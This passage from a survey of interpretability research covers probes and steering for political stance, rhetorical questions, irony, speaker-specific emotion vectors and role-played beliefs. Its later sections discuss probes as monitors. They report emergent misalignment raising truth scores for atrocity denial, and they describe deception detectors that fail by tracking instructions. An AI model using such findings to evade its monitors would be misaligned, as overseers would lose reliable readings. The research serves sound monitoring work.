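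The best head in each model ranked politicians left out of training with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes did no better overall, which suggests that the information lies along a direction.

Knowing each politician's party would be enough for much of this. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and don't overlap on the scale. A probe that separated them perfectly but ranked the members of each party at random would have a correlation of 0.75. If it also ranked members within each party with a correlation of r, the total would be:

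0.75 + 0.25r

A total of 0.85 therefore implies an r of about 0.4. The probes seem to capture some of the difference between a moderate and a radical in the same party, but most of the 0.85 comes from distinguishing between parties.

The same probes, without retraining, also ranked 400 news outlets by political slant when Kim and colleagues asked the models to write as each outlet, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. So the directions aren't limited to what the models remember about individual politicians. The researchers also applied a probe to essays, token by token. It gave liberal scores to a passage about a woman's right to make decisions about her body and conservative scores to one about immigration causing problems. These examples are illustrations, as the researchers left a systematic test for later.

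In real political text, stance is again mixed with topic. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked directly, the model named the author's party correctly for 64.4% of the tweets. A linear probe on the residual stream at layer 18 separated the parties with an AUROC of 0.945, or 0.935 under cross-validation. A difference-of-means direction at the same layer reached only 0.715. From this gap, Tam infers that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. But the probe also uses a single direction, so the gap may only mean that the difference of means picked up variation in topic and style that the trained probe learned to discount.

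Tweets from the two parties differ in topic, and some of the probe's accuracy probably comes from that. Tam broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One of the features most useful for predicting party responded to tweets about voting rights and democracy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all by Democrats. Another responded to attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and its top 30 were all by Republicans.

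Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, controlled for topic better. They took 970 news headlines on 17 topics and had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each. They also divided left and right into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Left | Right | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | equality | market | taxes, banking |
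| Diplomatic | globe | nation | immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | liberty | authority | guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | progress | tradition | religion, education |

In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, linear probes distinguished left from right statements with an average accuracy of 92% to 96% across the four dimensions, using the best layer for each. Topic can't explain this, because both statements in each pair respond to the same headline. Vocabulary might explain it, since GPT-4o was instructed to express equality in one statement and the market in the other. The probes also worked on statements from outside the dataset, but some of those came from the questionnaire that Hu and colleagues had used to define the four dimensions.

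Their comparison of directions gives some reason to doubt that one axis covers all topics. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the direction for economic equality, a left position, had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right position. By layer 28 the cosine was −0.17, and directions from different dimensions had become largely distinct. The early overlap may be partly an artefact. The directions came from principal component analysis, which doesn't determine which end of an axis is which, and the two sides are hard to tell apart in early layers. The layer 28 result is more informative, because the directions for the four left positions should still point the same way there if the model used one left–right axis for everything.

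### A side is a bundle of positions

Even a perfect left–right axis would not be an axis for support and opposition. In American politics, each side supports some restrictions and opposes others:

| Policy | Usual position on the left | Usual position on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter limits on guns | for | against |
| Stricter limits on abortion | against | for |
| Higher taxes on the rich | for | against |
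| Stricter limits on immigration | against | for |

Given equal numbers of texts from all eight cells, a probe that always identifies the side correctly would have an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting support, because supporters and opponents are each split evenly between left and right.

A researcher who used only gun limits and taxes could not tell whether a probe had found support for a policy or left-wing politics, because the left favours both policies. Testing the probe on abortion and immigration policies that the right favours would reveal the difference. A direction for support should still rank supporters above opponents, while a left–right direction would rank every pair the wrong way round. Transfer between topics can therefore distinguish the two, but only if the left favours some of the policies and the right favours others.

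Rewording a policy can also reverse whether a speaker supports it without changing the speaker's political side. For example, the entries in the second row would swap if it said "wider access to abortion". Support is therefore harder to track, because a direction for it has to reflect exactly what the speaker is supporting, whereas a left–right direction doesn't have to depend on how the policy is named.

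Published examples of steering suggest that the political directions track sides:

- Hu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B to the left and to the right. Left steering made it more positive about taxing the rich and more critical of inherited wealth. Right steering made it more negative about the tax and more supportive of inheritance.
- Kim and colleagues steered Llama-2-7b-chat while it wrote about the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law promoting nuclear energy. The left version praised the law for helping marginalised communities, and the right version praised it for reducing dependence on Russia and China. Both were in favour.
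- Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B the opening "Repealing Obamacare would". Both directions produced opposition to repeal. The left version quoted a Democratic senator, while the right version cited medical charities.

In the first example, the same intervention raised support for one thing and lowered it for another. In the other two, the attitude to the target stayed the same while the arguments or sources changed. A direction for support would not have had either effect. However, each example is a single output, and in the Obamacare case the steering may have been too weak to overcome the model's existing stance.

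The larger steering experiments also measured left-right position. Kim and colleagues generated 1,134 essays on nine issues and had GPT-4o rate each from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. When they steered at least 64 attention heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 in Llama and about 0.39 in the other two models. The effect was most reliable on immigration and abortion. The ratings don't measure whether an essay supports or opposes a policy, because an essay for abortion limits and one against gun limits would both be rated conservative.

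Tam's direction also brought in associations other than political positions. When asked for the best places in America to move to, the model recommended Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Steering did not affect its advice on cars and home energy.

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used a test that depends less on how a text sounds. They steered 256 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with difference-of-means directions while it answered the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements to agree or disagree with. In English, its answers moved toward the intended side with all 11 wordings of the prompt. Some statements appeal to the left and others to the right, so the effects of a direction that only made the model more agreeable would probably have partly cancelled out.

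The results in other languages are harder to interpret because steering often stopped the model from answering. Steering toward the liberal side left about 33 of the 62 Turkish answers unusable, compared with fewer than two in English at the same strength.

The distinction matters for monitoring because a sycophantic model agrees with both left-wing and right-wing users, so a left–right probe would give opposite readings for the same behaviour.

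### Looking for support with party held fixed

All the neurons and directions above come from labels of political side (party, voting record, or left and right answers). A probe trained on such labels can't learn what support has in common across policies that different sides favour. To find that, a researcher would label texts by whether they support a named policy, choose equal numbers of policies favoured by each side, and add disputes between members of the same party. None of the results above comes from such a comparison, though two are relevant to it.

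A feature in Tam's sparse autoencoder responded to heated, confrontational language from either party. Of its 30 strongest examples, 16 came from one party and 14 from the other. The feature could represent opposition regardless of party. But people also use confrontational language to defend things, and Tam did not test whether the feature separated opponents of a policy from its supporters.

The other comes from Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, who measured political side and evaluation separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, they built a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis, each from ten pairs of contrasting terms, and projected 9,493 common words onto both. They then repeated this with instructions to respond as a particular kind of person:

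| Instruction to the model | Relation between the two axes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost none | 0.02 |
| Helpful AI assistant | "liberal" words are slightly more "good" | 0.21 |
| American liberal Democrat | "liberal" words are "good" | 0.75 |
| American conservative Republican | "conservative" words are "good" | 0.79 |

The model represents political side and evaluation separately unless it takes a political role, in which case it links them as a person in that role would. Kozlowski and colleagues compared 33 such axes in eight models and found that the differences between the liberal and conservative roles were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84.

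They also trained probes to tell morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, using everyday examples such as lying to a supervisor about being sick, without assigning a role. They then applied them to actions on contested topics such as abortion, gun ownership and labour unions. For actions they expected conservatives to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% in the liberal role and 67% to 97% in the conservative role, depending on the type of probe.

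The actions were the same in both roles, so topic and wording can't explain the change. A fixed left–right direction can't explain it either, because the political side of the action stayed the same. The probes seem to detect whether the character the model is playing would approve of the action. This result is the closest in this section to a for-or-against signal that works for both political sides.

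It is still not a direction for supporting a policy. Approving of someone who refuses to join a union, for example, means favouring the action but usually goes with an unfavourable view of unions. The probes also read the model's state just before it answered, so, like the axis Lu and colleagues found, they may reflect the answer it was about to give. Within either role, approval and political side still coincide. They can be distinguished only by comparing the two roles, so anyone using such a probe as a monitor would need to know whose approval it was measuring.

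## Rhetorical questions and irony

In most of the texts discussed so far, the wording matches the stance, so a probe can do well by responding only to the wording. In rhetorical questions and irony, the wording and the stance differ. "Who would ever agree with this?" is phrased as a question but rejects a view, and "Wonderful, another tax" uses a word of praise to complain. If the sentiment direction found in film reviews responds mainly to words such as "wonderful", it will score the complaint as approval.

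### What a model has to combine

The difficulty index that Niu and Zhang built for stance detection puts a number on this mismatch. Of its seven scores, each from 0 to 4, one measures the gap between polarity and stance, and another measures implicitness, which covers sarcasm, metaphor and rhetorical implication. The scores combine as follows:

index = 0.65 × (average score / 4) + 0.35 × (highest score / 4)

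The second term lets one severe difficulty raise the index of an otherwise easy text. For example, an ironic tweet that names its target and needs no background knowledge might score 4 for the gap, 4 for implicitness and 0 for everything else. Its average would be 8/7 and its index 0.54. GPT-4o-mini was right on 57% of the tweets with an index between 0.5 and 0.6, and it labelled 70% of them as opposed. Those tweets are difficult for many reasons, so 57% is not the model's accuracy on irony.

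Niu and Zhang tried 15 prompting methods on 187 of the hardest tweets, including self-reflection, Wikipedia retrieval and debates between several model instances, but found little improvement. Methods that encouraged the model to infer a stance tended to produce stances that weren't there, while methods that made it more cautious caused it to miss real ones. Some of these tweets may not contain enough information to determine the author's stance.

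Research on sarcasm has mostly treated it as a conflict between two values. *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?* (2024) proposed a prompt that asks for a sentence's surface sentiment, then the speaker's true intention, and then a verdict. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025) assigns literal meaning, context, expectation and intention to separate agents and computes the discrepancy. Models now need less help to detect sarcasm. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether DeepSeek-v4-flash, a 2026 model, could serve as a judge. The model reached an F1 of 0.95 on irony and 0.995 on sarcasm in English, and 0.84 and 0.87 in Bengali. It only had to distinguish ironic or sarcastic texts from literal ones, which is easier than working out what the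 speaker thinks.

A model that handles irony should have both a sentence's literal polarity and the speaker's stance available, and the two should be able to differ. Whether both appear in the model's activations is a separate question.

### Probes on Twitter and Reddit

The most thorough study of this kind concerns rhetorical questions. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes to distinguish them from questions that ask for information. They used two datasets with human labels:

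| | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,997 | 971 |
| Labelled rhetorical | 2,332 (47%) | 609 (63%) |
| Used for training | 3,200 | 384 |
| Used for testing | 1,000 | 484 |
| Text given to the model | previous tweet and question | paragraph containing the question |
| Average length in tokens | 38.9 | 58.5 |

The main models were Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. At each layer, the researchers reduced the activations to their 64 main components and computed three directions: a difference of means and two linear probes (logistic regression and a support vector machine, which maximizes the margin between the classes). The activation at the last token gave more stable results than an average over all tokens, especially on the Reddit data.

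Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. The difference of means reached about 0.8 in the deeper layers. When Yao and colleagues applied directions learned on one dataset to the other, the AUROC fell only to 0.7 or 0.8.

By the standard of the earlier sections, that is successful transfer. It would be natural to conclude that the models have one direction for rhetorical questions and that each dataset yields a slightly noisy copy of it. Yao and colleagues checked by comparing the directions themselves and the order in which they ranked the same texts:

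| Directions compared | Cosine | Rank correlation | Overlap in top 20% | Overlap in bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means and trained probe, same dataset | mostly below 0.7 | about 0.6 to 0.8 | about 0.25 | about 0.5 |
| Same method, different datasets | about 0.2 to 0.4 | often 0.5 or lower in deep layers | often below 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

Within a dataset, the two trained probes gave almost identical results, so the choice between those two methods made little difference. But a probe trained on Twitter and one trained on Reddit produced lists of the most rhetorical texts with little overlap, measured as the number of texts on both lists divided by the number on either.

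### How two good probes can rank texts differently

Suppose one probe responds most to questions that open an argument, and another to quips. Both rank the same eight questions about a sugar tax:

| Question | Label | Rank on the argument probe | Rank on the quip probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What does the tax achieve? Nothing, and here is why." | rhetorical | 1 | 3 |
| "And who pays? The corner shop, which then closes." | rhetorical | 2 | 7 |
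| "A tax on lemonade? Seriously?" | rhetorical | 3 | 2 |
| "They're taxing squash now? What's next, water?" | rhetorical | 7 | 1 |
| "When does the tax start?" | informational | 4 | 5 |
| "Does it cover fruit juice?" | informational | 5 | 4 |
| "How much does it add per litre?" | informational | 6 | 8 |
| "Which other cities have one?" | informational | 8 | 6 |

Four rhetorical and four informational questions form 16 mixed pairs. Each probe ranks the rhetorical question higher in 13 of them, so both have an AUROC of 0.81, but no question is in both probes' top two.

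The directions need not even be similar. Imagine that arguing and quipping lie along two axes at right angles, and that rhetorical questions average 1.2 standard deviations above informational ones on each. If the scores follow a bell curve, either axis alone gives an AUROC of:

Φ(1.2 / √2) = 0.80

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The cosine between the axes is 0, and across a balanced dataset their scores correlate at only 0.26. A probe that adds the two axes together reaches 0.88. If the two directions instead have a cosine of 0.3 and each keeps its AUROC of 0.80, the correlation rises to 0.49. Those values are close to the ones Yao and colleagues measured, so an AUROC of 0.8 on a new dataset is what one would expect from two directions that share only a modest component.

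The overlap figures are harder to interpret. On the Reddit test set, each top fifth contains about 97 texts. An overlap of 0.2 means that two lists share about 32 texts, compared with 19 for random lists (an overlap of 0.11). Two probes that separated the labels perfectly but ordered the texts within each label at random would have expected overlaps of 0.19 at the top and 0.37 at the bottom. The top figure is lower because 63% of the texts are rhetorical, which leaves more candidates for the top of the list than for the bottom. Across datasets, the probes' rankings therefore seem to have little in common beyond separating the labels.

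Yao and colleagues take the lower overlap at the top as evidence that rhetorical questions vary more than informational ones. On Reddit, the share of questions labeled rhetorical could produce that difference by itself. On Twitter, where slightly fewer than half the questions are rhetorical, the label share alone would produce the opposite difference (a predicted overlap of 0.27 at the top and 0.23 at the bottom), so their explanation has better support there.

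Noise could also explain some of the disagreement. Overlap at the top was only about 0.25 even when the data stayed the same and just the method changed, and the Reddit directions were learned from 384 training examples. Comparing two directions learned from random halves of the Reddit data would show how much disagreement to expect from sampling alone.

The highest-ranked texts suggest that the disagreement between the Reddit and Twitter directions isn't all noise. Yao and colleagues scored the Reddit texts with both difference-of-means directions at layer 48 of Qwen3-32B. The text that scored highest on the Reddit direction was an argument against human self-importance, made through a series of rhetorical questions. The text that scored highest on the Twitter direction was a paragraph of legal advice that ended with a joke in question form, and it ranked 230th on the Reddit direction. The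 second-highest text on the Twitter direction was labelled informational and contained several real requests for clarification. The researchers think it ranked highly because of its surface form.

Some of what transfers between datasets may also be text length, or something correlated with it. The top 1% of texts averaged 189 tokens on the Reddit direction and 126 on the Twitter direction, both more than twice the average paragraph length. The researchers take the difference between the two directions as support for the idea that the Reddit direction reflects extended argument.

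### From rhetorical questions to stance

A probe trained to detect rhetorical questions can detect, at best, that someone is making a point, not which side they take. "Who could object to this tax?" and "Who could want this tax?" take opposite sides, but both are labeled rhetorical.

The comparison does not control for topic either. The rhetorical and informational questions are different texts, and people may well ask rhetorical questions more often about politics and informational ones more often about practical matters. Success on both Twitter and Reddit rules out an explanation based on topics peculiar to one dataset, but the same topic difference could exist on both sites.

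In an appendix, Yao and colleagues also report steering Qwen3-32B with difference-of-means directions. They gave the model 400 contexts from the Twitter dataset, half originally followed by a rhetorical question and half by an informational one, and asked for one short follow-up question. GPT-5.1 rated each generated question from 1 (purely informational) to 10 (strongly rhetorical).

Ratings rose fairly steadily with steering strength and reached about 7 at several of the seven layers tested. Steering had the most effect at layers 38, 43 and 45 and less at layers 31 and 56. Contexts that had originally led to rhetorical questions scored slightly higher.

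So the direction can be used to change what the model writes as well as to detect rhetorical questions. However, the rating instructions defined a rhetorical question partly by its persuasive tone, and the appendix has no comparison with a random direction. The researchers also didn't rate which side the new questions took. Steering with the Twitter and Reddit directions in the same contexts would have been more informative, because if they capture different kinds of rhetoric, one should produce more quips and the other more questions that set up an argument.

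### Reading irony from activations

Evidence on irony inside language models is thin. The closest thing to a controlled test comes from robotics. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-H2A*, built a robot whose face moves with the valence and arousal of a language model's activations, and they checked whether the valence reading could cope with sarcasm. They wrote 200 sets of three sentences, each with a context followed by a quotation:

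| Version | Context | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | bad | positive |
| Sincere | good | the same positive words |
| Literal | bad | negative |

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, valence at the end of the sentence was 0.19 lower in the sarcastic version than in the sincere one, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the main positive word of the quotation, such as "well", it was 0.22 lower. In Llama-3.2-3B, the differences were similar, at 0.20 and 0.16. The sarcastic and literal versions were much alike, with 81.5% of the pairs differing by less than 0.15.

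The quoted words are identical in the sarcastic and sincere versions, so the reading cannot depend on them alone. But the context also differs, so a reading that ignored the quotation and reflected only whether something bad had happened would also be lower in the sarcastic version than in the sincere one, and similar in the sarcastic and literal versions.

The way the researchers built the valence axis makes this explanation more plausible. A language model scores each candidate for the next word by taking the dot product of its final activation with that word's output vector. The axis is the average output vector of 50 positive words minus that of 50 negative words. Projecting the final activation onto it measures, apart from scaling, how much higher the model scores the positive words than the negative ones, on average. After a story about a ruined holiday, negative words are more likely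 whether or not the traveller is being sarcastic.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) looked for the layers where context changes the sentiment of words. He swapped activations between paired sentences, one layer at a time, and measured the change in the output of a sentiment probe at the end of the network. For sarcasm, the effect was largest at the last of the 12 layers.

The sarcasm pairs don't test whether the late peak marks a shift from literal to intended meaning. The sentences in a pair, such as "Perfect, amazing weather" and "Perfect, decent weather", differ in the strength of a word, not in whether the speaker was sincere. Simple swaps of positive for negative words peaked in the same layer as the sarcasm pairs. The late peak may partly reflect how close that layer is to the probe.

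Irony appears as a subject among the features found with sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of language model features, lists one from the middle of GPT-2 with the automatic label "words related to satire, humor, sarcasm, and irony". Such a feature could activate on a review that calls a novel satirical but not on a sarcastic remark.

### Steering toward irony

Liu, Zhan and colleagues tried to steer models to write more figuratively. For each language, they took up to 500 ironic texts and as many literal image captions, and used the difference between their mean activations as a steering direction. They did the same for sarcasm, metaphor and idiom. They then added each direction while four models continued a plain caption, and DeepSeek-v4-flash judged whether the result contained the intended figure of speech.

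Steering significantly increased metaphor in 21 of 24 combinations of model and language, irony in 14 of 24, and sarcasm in only 6 of 16. In Qwen3-8B, steering in English raised the rate of irony from 0.2% to 2.8% and left sarcasm at 0.4%. In a smaller English test with 50% stronger steering, Qwen3-8B produced no sarcasm, and 72% of the outputs that received a valid coherence score were largely incoherent.

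Ironic posts and image captions differ in far more than irony, so these directions have the same weakness as the skewed vaccine direction. A check by Liu, Zhan and colleagues supports this. When they replaced the captions with non-ironic texts from the same source as the ironic posts, the average irony gain rose from 2.3 to 13.5 points in Qwen3-8B, though it stayed near zero with both sets in Llama-3.1-8B.

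Averaging directions across languages also helped. In Qwen3-32B, the English irony direction raised the rate of irony in English by 10.4 points, while the average of the directions from the other five languages raised it by 30.8. Averaging probably cancels out features specific to each dataset, much as it did for the sentiment deltas.

Even the averaged directions were not specific to one figure of speech. In tests on English and Chinese, averages from the intended category raised that category's rate by 9.2 points overall, and averages from the other categories raised it by 6.7, so much of the effect could come from a general shift away from caption-like prose. Like the rhetorical-question labels, the judge's labels record whether irony is present, not what the speaker is for or against, and a caption about two men with skateboards, for example, gives a model little to take a position on.

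### The same sentence, meant and not meant

A proper test needs a sentence that is sincere in one context and ironic in another. The dataset from *(RSA)^2* (2025) could supply some of these. It has 50 short scenarios that each include an ironic remark, and the researchers modified each scenario by hand to create a second version where the speaker means the remark literally. Fifty pairs are few for training a probe but enough for testing one.

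The contexts also have to avoid the problem in the robot study, where sarcasm always followed bad events. One solution is to keep the event and change who is speaking. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "Oh, great, another meeting!", which is probably sarcastic if the speaker is known to dislike meetings. A full design would vary the event, the speaker and the wording:

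| Event | Speaker | Attitude to the event | "Great news." | "Terrible news." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council cancels the fireworks | fireworks fan | against | ironic | sincere |
| The council cancels the fireworks | owner of a frightened dog | for | sincere | ironic |
| The fireworks go ahead | fireworks fan | for | sincere | ironic |
| The fireworks go ahead | owner of a frightened dog | against | ironic | sincere |

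The design is balanced, like that of the restaurant texts proposed earlier, so that neither the event, the speaker nor the remark alone determines the stance or the irony.

The table also implies different results for stance and irony probes. When the fan hears that the fireworks are cancelled, a stance probe should give the same reading for "Great news" and "Terrible news", while an irony probe should give opposite readings. The stance reading should stay the same because the fan opposes the cancellation either way.

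Researchers should apply both the stance probe and the irony probe before the remark as well as after it. The stance probe could be correct before the remark because the event and the speaker already reveal the attitude, but the irony probe could not, because there is no remark yet that could be ironic or sincere. The same design would work for rhetorical questions such as "Who would agree to this?", which is a real question from someone recruiting volunteers and a criticism from someone who has just read the terms.

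## Whose attitude it is: speaker, quoted source and role

In the fireworks example, the same remark expressed opposite views depending on who made it. Chatbots add a difficulty, because one model writes in many voices. It answers as the assistant character, sums up what the user thinks, quotes newspapers and writes lines for villains. Anyone who wants to monitor the model's own stance has to ignore the attitudes it merely passes on. Suppose a user who dislikes the sugar tax receives these replies:

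| Reply | Attitude holder | Correct reading of the assistant's own stance |
|---|---|---|
| "The tax was a mistake." | the assistant | against |
| "You think the tax was a mistake." | the user | none |
| "You call the tax a mistake, and I disagree." | the user, then the assistant | for |
| A speech against the tax, written at the user's request | an invented speaker | none |

A probe that responds to the words "a mistake" would give the first three replies the same reading and would probably flag the speech too.

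### The present speaker and the other speaker

The most detailed evidence on how models represent who holds an attitude concerns emotions, not stances. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 in all.

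The researchers averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is the average over its stories minus the average over all emotions. They then found the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral transcripts, enough to cover half of the variance, and removed them from every vector. Each emotion appears equally often with each topic, so differences in topic can't affect the vectors as they affected the vaccine direction.

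To find out whose emotion the model represents, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a random emotion. In ordinary conversation an excited user tends to get an excited reply, so a probe for one speaker's mood would partly work for the other's. Random assignment breaks that link. They then computed four sets of vectors:

| | Activations from the human's turns | Activations from the assistant's turns |
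|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

The two sets of present-speaker vectors were highly similar, as were the two sets of other-speaker vectors. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal.

Low cosines are usually weak evidence, but this one is more informative because both vectors concern the same emotion. If the model used a single direction for anger no matter who was angry, the two vectors would be nearly parallel. The emotions are also related to one another in much the same way within each set, so the model seems to represent the same structure twice, along different directions. Sofroniew and colleagues think the second set represents both the other person's feelings and how the present speaker might react to them.

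Neither set of vectors is specific to a particular character. The vectors stayed much the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when they presented the dialogue as a story told by the assistant. The original vectors, which came from third-person stories, also resembled the present-speaker ones. An angry villain and an angry assistant would therefore activate much the same direction. A monitor built on that direction could exclude the user's anger but would still pick up the villain's.

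### Local readings and lasting states

The vectors also reflect the current passage more than anyone's lasting emotional state. The researchers wrote 16 texts in which one person feels one emotion and a second person feels another. Each emotion's vector became active at the word naming that emotion, even though the speaker was only describing someone else. When the text later referred back to one of the two people, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other vector stayed low. So the model can retrieve who feels what, but a probe applied at the emotion word would activate even when the speaker is only reporting someone else's emotion.

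An emotion vector can also activate for an emotion that nobody has expressed. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Increasing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the activation of the "terrified" vector during the user's cheerful message. The researchers attribute this to the model's assessment of the situation.

The best position for measuring the emotion in the assistant's own reply may be just before the reply starts. Emotion readings at the colon after "Assistant" had a correlation of 0.87 with the average readings over the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings from the end of the user's message.

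Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a lasting state. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, using dialogues in which the character showed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. The classifier was right in 76% of the cases with a hidden emotion and 39% of those on a neutral topic, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But on natural documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They conclude that if the model keeps a lasting record of a character's emotion, the record is probably non-linear or spread over earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it when needed. A linear probe on the current token would miss either kind of record.

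The finding about speakers comes from one model. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the story experiment on Gemma 2 27B and found a similar map of emotions, but did not compare speakers. The map's valence axis correlated with human ratings at 0.72, slightly lower than the correlation for Claude. Emotions also differ from stances, since anger at the tax and anger at its critics are the same emotion but opposite stances.

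### What a character believes and what is so

Beliefs are closer to stances, because a belief is an attitude to a specific claim. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for them in Mistral-7B with stories designed to separate a character's belief from the facts. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement about the milk and trained probes on every attention head for two labels, whether the statement is true and whether Noor believes it:

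| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | the pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | the pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| no | the pitcher contains almond milk | yes | no |
| no | the pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes |

If all four cases are equally common, a probe that detects only truth scores 50% on Noor's beliefs. As with the author's stance toward the library, a linear probe can find her belief only if the model has already combined "the statement is true" with "she saw the swap".

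The truth of the statement could be predicted from many heads. Most heads did no better than chance on the character's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. So at least part of this small model represented a belief as belonging to someone, separately from the facts. Zhu and colleagues describe the label for the character's belief as the belief of others, and the label for the statement's truth as the model's own belief. The latter description is generous, because that label records only what happened in the story, which a model could represent without holding any view of its own.

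Steering supports the probe result, but adding the direction for the character's belief did not help by itself. Mistral answered 33% of the questions about false beliefs correctly without steering and 30% with that direction added. A direction toward cases where the character believes a false statement raised accuracy to 66%, but lowered it from 95% to 85% on questions where the character was right. Steering apparently had to push the model toward disagreement between the character and the facts to improve accuracy on false beliefs. GPT-4 already answered 98% of the same false-belief questions correctly, so Mistral's weak baseline is little evidence about larger models, either at the time or now.

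### Playing a character who is wrong

Noor is someone the model reads about. When a model plays Darwin, it asserts Darwin's beliefs in the first person, and a monitor has to tell whether the model has changed its view or only its voice. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with a truth probe, trained on 1,600 plain true and false statements. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B 15 historical roles and compared two kinds of claim, both false today:

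- **Era-believed claims** are ones the character would have accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light.
- **Era-false claims** are about the same topics, but the character would have rejected them too.

The two cases match in truth and topic, so a difference between them should come from the character's endorsement or from something that goes with it, such as plausibility.

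A system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation) was enough to make Llama answer questions about its identity in character every time, but the truth readings barely moved. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised the score for claims that the character's era believed, but that are now considered false, by 0.05, to 0.43. Claims that are true today and that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. The era's false beliefs must have scored about 0.38 before the model took on any role, probably because discarded science sounds more plausible than most falsehoods.

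Taking on a role lowered the scores of era-false claims more than those of era-believed claims. On the probe's raw scale, the difference was 0.86 with a system prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning. The researchers read this as a small shift that favours what the character believed. However, the difference after fine-tuning was close to zero when they used a probe retrained on each fine-tuned model and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

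Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate era-believed from era-false claims, and its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction. A cosine near zero is expected, because both kinds of claim are false and separating them doesn't require information about truth. The result still makes it unlikely that the truth probe was measuring what the character would say. But the new direction could represent plausibility or a period flavour as easily as endorsement.

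The models' behaviour fits the truth readings. The researchers presented a claim as the model's own statement, then objected that many experts disagree. The fine-tuned Llama stood by 14% of era-believed claims, 0.5% of era-false claims and 65% of claims true in both periods. It often retracted a claim while staying in character.

More thorough training changed this. Open Character Training teaches a model from a written description of a character's voice and worldview, and then from the model's own reflections as that character. After this training, Llama defended 62% of era-believed claims, and their truth scores rose by 0.12. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material (here, bad medical advice) makes a model misbehave broadly. It raised the truth scores of claims that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. A role can therefore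 change a model's answers with or without changing its truth scores, and the answers alone don't show which has happened.

This contrasts with the moral judgments that Kozlowski and colleagues studied, where the same probes gave opposite readings when Llama played a liberal and a conservative. A model's representation of approval seems to match the character it plays, while its representation of factual truth mostly remains the assistant's. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so the comparison is rough. If the pattern holds, a truth probe can help show that a model is only playing a part when it denies a fact, but not when it voices an opinion.

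### When the probe follows the instruction

Sturgeon and colleagues wrote the claims themselves. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models generate claims while playing flat-earthers, medieval physicians and 13 other characters who deny established facts. They collected 8,916 answers, half from the characters and half from the default assistant, and tested eight existing probes for truth or deception.

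The false answers all came with a role in the system prompt and the true ones without it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role. When the researchers placed both answers under the same role, many of the probes failed. Further tests separated truth from things that usually accompany it. In one, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. In another, the system prompt described a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may not say so. Every existing probe failed at least one of the three tests of this kind, and many strongly tracked compliance with instructions or how likely the answer was. A simple linear probe, trained on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with instructions, passed all three.

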